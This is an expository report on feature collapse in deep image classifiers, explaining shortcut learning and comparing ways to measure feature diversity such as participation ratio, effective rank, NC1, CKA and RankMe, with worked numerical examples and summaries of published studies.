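# Feature Collapse in Deep Classifiers: Why Training Favours a Few Dominant Cues and How to Measure the Loss of Diversity

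## What is feature collapse in a classifier?

Feature collapse is a loss of variety in a neural network's internal signals as it trains. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, computes hundreds or thousands of these signals for each input. After a collapse, many of them rise and fall together, so the network makes far fewer distinct measurements of its input than its size suggests. Such a classifier may also base its answers on very few properties of the input, and would then fail when those properties point to the wrong class.

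A network is trained to sort photographs by whether they contain a cow. Nearly all the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, and nearly all have the usual body shape and coat texture. A *cue* is a property of the input that helps predict the label, and this network has at least three: grass, shape and texture. It could score well using any one of them, but the choice matters when they don't appear together, as in a photograph of a cow on a beach.

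Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of this kind through a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. This test covered only three pictures, but the main experiment used wildlife cameras at 20 fixed sites in the American Southwest. A network trained on some of the sites misclassified 19.06% of new animal pictures from those sites and 41.04% of pictures from sites not in its training data, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites, so the background probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lighting and camera type also changed.

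A *distribution shift* is a difference of this sort between the training data and the data a classifier is later used on. Without one, we cannot tell from a test whether a classifier uses a grass rule or a shape rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails on data of another kind. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons by position, because the training stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the positions changed.

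### From photograph to label

A deep classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an input $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, $h(x)$. A linear layer then computes one score per class, $y = W h(x) + b$, where the weight matrix $W$ has a row for each class and $b$ is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the weights of both parts to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*. For an example whose correct class is $k$, the loss is

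$$\ell(y,k) = -\log \frac{\exp(y_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(y_j)},$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability close to one costs almost nothing. The features enter this formula only through the scores. If grass alone makes "cow" nearly certain on every training photograph, the formula offers very little further reward for registering the shape of the animal.

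Each of the $d$ numbers in $h(x)$ is a *feature*, or channel, whatever it responds to, and all the features of a layer together are its *representation*. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, each channel starts as a grid of values, one for each region of the picture, and the network usually averages the grid to a single number before the linear layer. Many papers also use "feature" for shape or colour, but this report calls anything of that kind, such as grass, a cue.

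To study the features, a researcher runs $n$ photographs through the network and stacks the results in an activation matrix with one row per photograph and one column per channel. The *covariance matrix* records how the columns vary together:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i)-\bar h\big)\big(h(x_i)-\bar h\big)^{\top},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the rows. The entry $C_{jk}$ is positive when channels $j$ and $k$ tend to exceed their averages on the same photographs, and the diagonal entry $C_{jj}$ is the variance of channel $j$. Dividing $C_{jk}$ by $\sqrt{C_{jj}C_{kk}}$ gives the *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale. If one channel takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on three photographs and another takes 0, 10 and 20, their correlation is exactly 1, and the second channel adds nothing that the first did not already supply.

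Pairwise correlations can understate redundancy. If two channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, and a third is their sum, the third has a correlation of only about 0.71 with each of the others. Yet the three channels vary in just two independent directions. Correlation can also come from the photographs. If grass appears in every cow picture and in no other, a channel for grass and a channel for body shape will be correlated even though they compute different things. Detecting the difference requires pictures that show one cue without the other.

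Covariance describes how features vary, but not what they represent. To study that, researchers use the *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter freezes the network and trains a separate linear classifier on the features of one layer. In ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, the error of such probes fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 in a layer near the end of the network. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, but they make it easier for a linear classifier to identify the class.

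A probe can predict something other than the label the network was trained on. For example, we could probe the cow classifier for coat texture. If the probe succeeded, we would know that texture is easy to recover from the features, but not whether the classifier's own weights $W$ use it.

### Three things that can go missing

Suppose the cow classifier has 512 channels in its last hidden layer. Early in training, they respond to various edges, colours and patterns. By the end, 500 of them might track the amount of green in the lower half of the picture. The layer still has 512 channels, but most have become copies of one another.

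Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023) described a fault of this type in *ConvNeXt V2* and called it feature collapse. They had trained ConvNeXt, a convolutional image network, to reconstruct images with 60% of the patches removed. Many channels were dead or saturated, and activations had become "redundant across channels". Channel diversity also fell in a version trained on labels, but only in the final layers. Woo and colleagues thought cross-entropy was the likely cause, since it favours features that separate the classes and suppresses the rest, but this was their interpretation of the measurements and they did not test it separately. The name for this fault is not settled either. *BenthicDINO* (2026), on learning from sonar images, calls the same problem of dead and redundant channels "representation collapse".

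A classifier can also lose the differences between cows. A brown cow and a spotted one, or a calf in a barn and a bull in a field, may end up with almost identical feature vectors. The extreme case is neural collapse, a late stage of training in which "features collapse to their class mean" (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). A network that only has to detect cows can discard these differences, but someone who later wants to use the same features to tell breeds apart would need them.

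The network may also never learn a useful cue, or may learn it but give it no weight in the decision. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on artificial images in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. Linear probes on one of the trained networks recovered colour almost without error and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than before training. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, treats this as the problem to solve and looks for training methods that make a network extract more information from its data.

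These losses are easy to confuse, but none of them implies the others. In the following examples, each cue is +1 when present and −1 when absent, and a positive score means cow. A network in which every channel computes grass + shape + texture has 512 copies of one signal, yet it uses all three cues, and a cow on a beach still scores −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If every channel computes grass alone, the channels are just as redundant, but the cow on the beach scores −1. A third network might have varied features, with separate, barely correlated channels for green colour, the texture of grass blades and the line of the horizon, and still have learned nothing about animals.

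Differences within a class can survive even when every feature is a copy of the same one. For example, 512 features that all measure grass still distinguish a cow in a meadow from a cow in a barn. These differences can also disappear while the features remain varied. If a network gives every member of a class the same vector, its features can still vary in up to 999 independent directions when there are 1,000 classes, but in only one when there are two, such as cow and no cow.

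In this report, *feature collapse* means a fall during training in the number of independent directions in which a classifier's features vary. Unless stated otherwise, these are the features in the layer just before the final linear classifier. A network that starts with few directions and keeps them has not collapsed, because the definition compares a network with its own earlier state. Noise causes slight variation in almost every direction, so researchers use counts that give weak directions little weight, such as the effective rank. The count falls when channels copy one another, and often when differences within classes disappear. The definition excludes reliance on a few cues because that is a claim about how the classifier uses its inputs and needs separate evidence.

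### Other meanings of the name

Several research groups use "feature collapse" or a similar term for something else, and one of them considers it desirable. *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2024) uses the term for what happens when inputs that play the same role in a task come to receive the same representation. For example, a network that has learned to recognise grass should represent two patches of grass the same way even if their pixels differ.

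Laurent and colleagues ran their experiments on artificial sentences. The vocabulary has 1,200 words, divided into three concepts (vegetables, dairy and meat). Each of the 1,000 classes is a particular sequence of 15 concepts, and the network learns from five example sentences per class. When all words were equally common, the word vectors gathered at three points, one for each concept, and the network classified every test sentence correctly. The researchers then made some words far rarer than others. A plain network reached only 45% accuracy, while one that rescaled each word vector to a standard size stayed at 100%, and its word vectors again gathered by concept.

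Three points span only two directions, so this process would count as a loss of diversity under the definition above. Discarding the difference between a potato and a carrot is harmless in this task, however, because that difference never affects the label in training or in the test.

In research on uncertainty, feature collapse means that the feature extractor gives unfamiliar inputs feature vectors close to those of familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers whose final stage is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain as an input's feature vector moves away from those of the training examples. If the extractor gives a photograph of a tractor a feature vector close to those of cows, the final stage will classify it as a cow with high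 confidence.

The researchers tested whether such models could tell the images they had trained on, small pictures of animals and vehicles, from photographs of house numbers. One model scored 0.498 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though it was 93.6% accurate on its ordinary task. With an extractor built to roughly preserve distances between inputs, the score rose to 0.959. The two extractors also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. Jimenez and Katzfuss also use "feature collapse" to mean that distinct inputs have identical feature vectors, in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*.

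This failure can overlap with a loss of directions. Once a network has discarded a direction, it cannot distinguish two inputs that differ only along that direction, whether or not either is familiar. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, reports that training on labels reduces the effective rank of the features, and reduces it severely when all the data come from a single domain.

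The largest body of work on collapse concerns self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels. A common method makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give both the same output vector, or embedding. A network can do this by giving every image the same vector. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls this complete collapse and identifies a subtler form, dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary but stay within a low-dimensional part of the space.

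Hua and colleagues compared three versions of one network with 128 outputs. With no safeguard, the outputs barely varied, and a linear probe reached 35.44% accuracy. Forcing each output to have a fixed variance raised accuracy to 70.85%, but the average strength of correlation between outputs was 0.99. Removing the correlations as well raised accuracy to 84.41%. The problem also occurs in methods that push the vectors of different images apart. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained one of these on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that its 128-dimensional embeddings had almost no variance along a number of directions.

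Dimensional collapse is geometrically the same as feature collapse as defined here, and the same measurements apply to both. However, a self-supervised network must ignore whatever the alterations to its inputs change, while a classifier can drop anything that does not help it predict labels, so a cause or remedy established in one setting needs separate evidence in the other. Model collapse is a different phenomenon. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use the term for the decline of generative models trained on AI-generated data over successive generations.

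## How is the diversity of features measured?

Detecting feature collapse requires counting the independent directions in the features. There is no standard way to do this, and the several methods researchers use can give results that differ by a factor of twenty for the same features. All of them start from the activation matrix, usually with each channel's mean subtracted from its column.

### Comparing channels in pairs

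The simplest approach is to compare every pair of columns. If $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between channels $j$ and $k$, the *mean squared correlation* of $d$ channels is

$$q = \frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{j\neq k} r_{jk}^2 .$$

The measure is 0 when no two channels are correlated and 1 when every channel is a rescaled copy of every other. Squaring the correlations gives −1 and 1 the same weight, which is sensible because a channel and its negative carry the same information.

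An average over all pairs can be close to zero even when many channels are copies of one another. Suppose 512 channels form 64 groups of eight, identical within a group and uncorrelated between groups. Each channel then has a correlation of 1 with seven others and 0 with the remaining 504, so $q$ is 7/511, or about 0.014, even though seven-eighths of the channels are redundant.

The *mean pairwise cosine distance* compares the directions of the columns instead. Writing $h_j$ for column $j$,

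$$D = \frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\left(1-\frac{h_j^{\top}h_k}{\lVert h_j\rVert\,\lVert h_k\rVert}\right).$$

Woo and colleagues used a version of this distance to measure channel diversity in ConvNeXt. It is close to 0 when the channels are near-duplicates. The cosine equals the correlation if the channels have a mean of zero, but many researchers don't subtract the mean. Two independent channels that each have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 have a cosine of 0.9, so the distance between them is only 0.1 even though they are uncorrelated. This matters in practice because many networks output only non-negative features. The distance can also overstate diversity. A channel and its exact negative are at a distance of 2, the maximum, although one of them is redundant.

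Some papers report the cosine similarity between examples, which are the rows of the matrix. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, track it in a network that learns to predict the features of missing text. A rise means that different sentences are getting nearly the same vector. However, the measure can miss copied channels. If every channel copies one signal with a mean of zero, all the rows lie on a single line, but some point in opposite directions, so their average cosine can be close to 0.

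### From correlations to a count of directions

To count directions, researchers compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the features along one of them. The *participation ratio* is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $D$, and so is the ordinary rank of the matrix, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. But one additional tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one and barely changes the participation ratio, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper cites earlier work in which a participation ratio of 20, for example, meant that the 20 largest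 eigenvalues typically accounted for 70–80% of the variance.

The participation ratio has a simple link to correlation. Rescale every channel to have a variance of 1, so that the covariance matrix becomes the correlation matrix $R$. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is $d$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries of $R$. The $d$ diagonal entries contribute 1 each, and the $d(d-1)$ others contribute $q$ on average. Therefore

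$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{d^2}{d + d(d-1)q} = \frac{d}{1+(d-1)q}.$$

For the 64 groups of eight, the formula correctly gives 512/(1 + 7) = 64. Even weak correlation can matter a lot in a wide layer, because the participation ratio approaches $1/q$ as $d$ grows and never exceeds it. If the typical correlation has a size of 0.1, then $q$ is 0.01 and the ratio stays below 100 even with thousands of channels.

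For channels of equal variance, then, the participation ratio and the mean squared correlation give the same information, so reporting both adds nothing. To learn more about how the variance is distributed, a researcher needs a different function of the eigenvalues.

### A worked example

Take four channels, each with a variance of 1, and let every pair have a correlation of 0.9:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.9&0.9\\0.9&1&0.9&0.9\\0.9&0.9&1&0.9\\0.9&0.9&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

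Multiplying $R$ by the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7 times the same vector, so 3.7 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying $R$ by any vector whose entries sum to zero gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 times that vector. There are three independent vectors of this kind, so the eigenvalues are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Nearly all the variation lies in the direction where the four channels rise and fall together.

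The participation ratio is 4² / (3.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 16/13.72, or 1.17. The formula based on correlation gives the same result, since $q$ is 0.81 and 4/(1 + 3 × 0.81) is also 1.17.

The *stable rank* divides the total variance by the largest eigenvalue:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\max_i\lambda_i} = \frac{4}{3.7} = 1.08.$$

Stable rank detects a single dominant direction well, but it doesn't measure how the remaining variance is distributed. If one direction has half the variance, the stable rank is 2 whether the other half lies in one direction or in a thousand.

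The *effective rank*, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli introduced in 2007, uses the whole spectrum. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

The shares here are 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025. Their entropy is 0.072 + 3 × 0.092 = 0.349, and its exponential is 1.42.

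Many papers instead compute the shares from the singular values of the activation matrix. After centring, these are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. In the example, the singular values are in the proportions 1.924, 0.316, 0.316 and 0.316, which give shares of 0.670, 0.110, 0.110 and 0.110. The entropy is 0.997 and the effective rank is 2.71. The effective rank has almost doubled for the same features because taking square roots raises the share of the weak directions.

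The gap can be far larger in a wide layer. For example, a ten-class network with 512 channels might have nine equally strong directions that hold 95% of the variance, while the other 503 share the remaining 5% equally. A second network, for comparison, might have features that vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the rest.

| Features | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank, covariance eigenvalues | Effective rank, singular values |
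|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four channels, all correlations 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 2.71 |
| Nine strong directions, 503 weak ones | 9.5 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 221 |
| Fifty equal directions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Computing effective rank from singular values instead of covariance eigenvalues can reverse the order of two networks. The network with 50 equal directions has nearly four times the other's effective rank with covariance eigenvalues, but less than a quarter of it with singular values. For any set of centred features, the four counts in a row never decrease from left to right.

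Both conventions are consistent with Roy and Vetterli's definition, which applies to the singular values of any matrix. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, while those of an activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, and Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, all credit Roy and Vetterli, but Gowda and Mittal use the activation matrix and Gupta uses a covariance matrix. The choice also differs in recent work on networks that learn by predicting their own features. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, use singular values, while Dinh and Vo use covariance eigenvalues. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also uses covariance eigenvalues, for image classifiers. Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026), in *PEIRA*, define effective rank on the feature covariance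 but credit Garrido and colleagues, whose formula uses the singular values of the embeddings. An effective rank of 13 in one paper and 221 in another could describe the same network, so a published value means little without its formula.

Effective rank can also distinguish networks with nearly the same stable rank. Gowda and Mittal report both measures because stable rank responds mainly to one dominant direction and effective rank to the spread of the rest. They trained 4,084 small networks on artificial regression tasks. In 1,045 of them, the stable rank fell early and stayed low, averaging 1.17, while the effective rank ended above 1.5. Another 1,106 had a stable rank of about 1.00 and an effective rank of at most 1.5, so they had essentially a single direction left. In the first group, 41% of networks reached a very low training loss, compared with 0.9% in the second.

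### Variation between and within classes

None of these counts uses the labels. A ten-class network with nine directions may have lost all the differences within its classes, or it may have kept many of them and lost the distinction between some of the classes. To tell these cases apart, split the covariance into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_{c} p_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^{\top}}_{\Sigma_{\text{between}}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p_c\,\mathrm{Cov}(h\mid c)}_{\Sigma_{\text{within}}}.$$

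Here $p_c$ is the proportion of examples in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of that class and $\mu$ is the overall average. The *within-class variance fraction* is

$$\rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{within}})}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the variances on the diagonal. A value of 0 means that every cow has the same feature vector, and a value near 1 means that class explains very little of the variation.

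This fraction measures how much of the variation lies within classes, but not how many directions that variation occupies. One network in *Beyond the Class Subspace* classified yoga images into four classes. Its within-class fraction was 0.651, so most of the variance lay within the classes, but its effective rank was only about 4.5.

The split also gives a reference value for a collapsed classifier. The deviations $\mu_c-\mu$, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so $C$ class means span at most $C-1$ directions. If all variation within classes disappears, the features vary only in these directions. If the classes are also equally common and their means equally far apart, as in neural collapse, the $C-1$ eigenvalues are equal and every count in the table above is $C-1$. Unequal class sizes or unevenly spaced means give lower counts.

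A perfectly separated ten-class problem should therefore give a count of 9, however wide the layer. In a 1,000-class problem, a count of 9 would mean that most of the distinctions between classes had shrunk to almost nothing. Counts from networks trained on different numbers of classes are therefore comparable only relative to each network's $C-1$.

NC1 is a stricter measure of the loss of differences within classes. It comes from the 2020 paper in which Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse. In the form that Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning*, use,

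$$\mathrm{NC1} = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}\right).$$

Some papers also divide by the number of classes. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. NC1 is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, summed over the directions that separate the class means. It approaches zero as the features in each class cluster more tightly around their mean.

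NC1 does not measure variation in directions that do not separate the class means. Suppose two equally common classes have means at −1 and 1 along one axis, with no spread within either class along it, and both have a variance of 3 along a second axis. NC1 is 0, the value it would have under complete collapse, but the within-class fraction of the total variance is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

NC1 can also fall in a network that has learned nothing. Nam and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits with a tiny learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights. The weights shrank almost to zero and training accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing, yet NC1 fell from about 120,000 to less than a trillionth. The researchers attribute this to NC1's sensitivity to the scale of the outputs, but that explanation is incomplete because multiplying all the features by the same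 number leaves the formula's result unchanged. Numerical error in features this small is another possible cause. A low NC1 is evidence of neural collapse only if the classifier is also accurate.

### Comparing two networks

Two networks can have the same effective rank and completely different features. *Linear centred kernel alignment*, or linear CKA, compares them directly. Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2019. Run the same $n$ photographs through both networks in the same order, subtract the column means, and call the resulting matrices $X$ and $Y$. Then

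$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the channels, rotating the feature space or multiplying all the features by one number makes no difference, so the two networks need not have matching channels or even the same width. The two matrices can also come from one network at two points in training.

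CKA measures similarity rather than diversity, so two networks that have collapsed in the same way score 1. Strong directions also dominate the score. If a second network keeps only the strongest direction of the four correlated channels in the worked example, its CKA with the original is 3.7/√(3.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or 0.999, even though it has lost the other three directions. High CKA between an early and a late version of a classifier therefore does not rule out feature collapse.

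Nam and colleagues adapted CKA to measure collapse. They compare a network's features with an ideal set that spans only the network's own outputs, and subtract the CKA from 1. A value of 0 means the network has no features beyond those its outputs require. In the failed digit experiment, this measure rose from 0.59 to 1.0 during training, so shrinking weights did not register as collapse. It can be computed without labels, but in its present form it assumes a balanced task, such as one with equally common classes.

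### Choices that change the result

*Centring*, or subtracting the mean, can change the participation ratio greatly. For 100 independent channels, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the ratio is 100 with centring but 3.9 without it, because the shared offset looks like one very strong direction. The term "centred" can be ambiguous. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each channel's average over the inputs from subtracting each input's average over the channels, and the two generally give different counts. The first is the right choice for feature collapse, which concerns how features vary from one input to another.

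Effective rank also depends on how the channels are scaled. Two uncorrelated channels with equal variance have an effective rank of 2. Multiplying one of them by 10 makes its variance 100 times larger and reduces the effective rank, computed from covariance eigenvalues, to 1.06. This contradicts Gupta's statement that effective rank stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling are guaranteed to leave it unchanged. Giving every channel a variance of 1 removes the dependence on channel scale, but it also gives a channel that barely responds the same weight as one that dominates the classifier's scores. Reporting effective rank with and without this step shows whether the conclusion depends on it.

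A *dead channel*, which outputs the same value for every photograph, cannot be rescaled. It has no variance, so computing its correlation with other channels would require dividing by zero. A dead channel does not affect the counts based on covariance, but software that replaces the missing correlations with zeros makes the layer look more diverse. Adding four dead channels to the four correlated ones lowers $q$ from 0.81 to 0.17, although the features are no more varied. It is better to exclude dead channels from $q$ and report how many there are.

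*Too few photographs* also distort the count. A centred matrix with $n$ rows has at most $n-1$ independent directions, however wide the layer is. Gowda and Mittal's artificial tasks used networks whose hidden layers had a base width of 256, but they computed ranks on a training set of only 32 examples, so no count could exceed 32.

The bias begins well before this limit. Even independent channels have small chance correlations in a finite sample, and the formula for the participation ratio shows how quickly these add up. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule for the bias. When a researcher can observe every channel in the layer, it reduces to

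$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

The rule assumes that the feature vectors have similar lengths and that all the numbers are large. With 500 photographs, a true value of 200 would be measured as about 143. Small samples lower high values more than low ones, so they make collapse look milder than it is. With 100 photographs, a fall from 200 to 20 during training would be measured as a fall from about 67 to 17.

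The bias arises because the usual calculation includes products that pair a photograph with itself. Chun and colleagues correct for this by averaging only over products of different photographs, and they can treat channels the same way when those are also a sample. A cruder check is to repeat the measurement with more and more photographs until the count levels off. In one test with 2,048 outputs, *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) found that 10,000 images were enough for more than 95% of the final effective rank.

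Noise raises the count instead. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studies transformers, the networks behind most language models, by averaging the internal state for each word or word fragment over several contexts. An average over few contexts is noisy, and the noise adds roughly equal variance in every direction. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the participation ratio from the covariance between the two halves' averages, since the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other.

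Measured diversity depends on which images are used as well as how many. Neural collapse describes the training examples, and new examples may still vary within each class, so measuring on training data alone can exaggerate what the network has lost. When Garrido and colleagues moved from the training collection to other image collections, the effective rank fell by around 50%, but the number of singular values above a small threshold hardly changed. They suggest that some features are less common in the new images, which weakens their directions without eliminating them. The networks ranked in mostly the same order on both sets of images, so comparing networks on one fixed set is safer than comparing absolute values.

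Finally, the measurements must come from the same layer. Gowda and Mittal report the lowest rank found in any layer as their main result for the artificial tasks, and also report the rank of the second-to-last hidden layer for comparison with earlier work. The lowest rank can fall without a fall in the rank of the second-to-last hidden layer. In a convolutional network, it also matters whether the measurement is taken before or after the network averages each channel over the image, because averaging removes any variation that depends only on position.

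### Does a higher count mean better accuracy?

Garrido and colleagues proposed using rank to choose between self-supervised networks without labelled data, which would work if rank predicted accuracy. Their measure, RankMe, is the effective rank of the projector's output, computed from singular values. The projector is a group of extra layers that researchers use during training and then discard.

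The argument for RankMe is that a linear classifier cannot add new directions to the features it receives, apart from one that its bias terms can add. Features that span too few directions therefore cannot fit labels that need more. By the same argument, increasing the rank (the number of independent directions) stops helping once it exceeds the number of classes.

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 networks trained with five self-supervised methods, using linear probes on 11 datasets. Within a method, networks with higher rank generally had higher accuracy. When the researchers used RankMe to choose training settings, accuracy on ImageNet was on average less than half a percentage point lower than when they used labels. The gap was sometimes larger. For one setting of a method called VICReg, the network with the best RankMe score classified car models with 51.1% accuracy, while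 the one chosen using ImageNet labels reached 55.7%. The researchers concluded that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advised against using rank to compare different methods.

RankMe is still used, for example in *Mind the Gap* (2026), to assess how well models of medical tissue images work at different magnifications. In a broader test, *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared RankMe with linear-probe accuracy on six datasets for 260 vision models, 209 of them trained on labels. The study computed RankMe from the features that a model keeps after training, since public models rarely include the projector. The results give reasons for caution, because the rank correlation between RankMe and accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46 depending on the dataset, where 1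 means that the two orderings agree perfectly.

The relationship was much stronger among models with the same type of architecture. For example, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the correlation was 0.24 across all models but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four architecture families. The correlation was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of family and dataset.

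Much of this may reflect the width of the models, because a wider layer can have a higher effective rank and larger models tend to be more accurate for other reasons. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of channels, the correlation for models trained on labels became negative on all six datasets, and significantly so on two. In the RegNet family, it fell from 0.80 to −0.83 on one satellite image dataset. Dividing by width is an imperfect correction, but these results do not support the idea that a classifier is better when it uses a larger share of its available directions.

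Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor of accuracy in the study. It is the number of directions in which one can move locally among the data points, estimated from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. A curved sheet has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even if it bends through a hundred directions. Intrinsic dimension correlated negatively with accuracy on every dataset, from −0.18 to −0.76, so accurate models tended to have features that were locally simple, even when they spread over many directions overall. Arputharaj and colleagues suspect that RankMe predicts accuracy less consistently because it counts every direction with appreciable variance, including those that contain only noise.

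Gupta used effective rank to predict whether more labelled examples would improve a classifier built on fixed features. The predictor was the effective rank of the variation within classes, divided by the number of labelled examples per class. Across 49 tasks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.64 with the gain in accuracy from doubling the labels. But the ratio and the gain both shrink as the number of labels grows, and controlling for that number reduced the correlation to 0.32.

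These studies compare finished networks, so they do not establish what happens to accuracy when one classifier's rank falls during training. An experiment by Nam and colleagues shows why the fall alone would be hard to interpret. They trained three networks of the same type on 10,000 small pictures in ten classes, one with correct labels, one with 10% of the labels shuffled, and one with all of them shuffled. All three ended up with about ten significant features and scored below 0.1 on the CKA-based measure of collapse. Their accuracy on new pictures differed, because features learned from random labels have little to do with the real classes. Researchers have to use probes or change the cues in the picture to find out which cues the remaining features carry and whether the classifier relies on them.

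## Do features become more correlated as training proceeds?

The features of an image classifier often become less varied late in training, mainly in the last layers and on the training images. Most of the evidence is indirect, because few researchers have tracked the correlations between channels throughout training. In some networks the features span more directions as training proceeds, while in others they span very few from the start.

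### Channels in finished networks

To compare channels directly, Woo and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through several networks and recorded the grid of values each channel produced. For each photograph, they computed the cosine distance between every pair of grids in a layer, halved it so that it ranged from 0 (same pattern) to 1 (opposite pattern), and averaged the results.

Measured by these distances, channel diversity falls only in the final layers of the ConvNeXt trained on labels, which classifies 83.8% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly. These layers are closest to the loss, which fits the researchers' suggestion that cross-entropy causes the fall.

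However, this compares layers of fully trained networks, not points in time during training. If the last layers of an untrained ConvNeXt also have similar channels, training did not cause the similarity.

The distance also depends on where in a photograph two channels respond, so it doesn't measure feature collapse as defined here. Suppose two channels always respond to the object in the middle of the picture, one strongly to cows and weakly to tractors, the other the reverse. Their grids have the same pattern on every photograph, so their distance is 0. But after averaging over the grid, they are very different features. The ConvNeXt result suggests where to look for a loss of diversity, but it cannot establish when it happens.

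### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked classifiers through training. They used three types of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (all small photographs), and ImageNet. Training lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet and 350 on the others. They trained 480 networks with various learning rates and kept the one with the lowest final test error for each of the 21 combinations of network type and dataset.

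Much of the change took place after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, a period Papyan and colleagues call the terminal phase of training. In practice, they counted it as starting at a training accuracy of 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because some images have wrong labels. The loss is still above zero at this point. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces the loss on an example from about 0.01 to 0.0001, so the weights keep changing even though no prediction changes.

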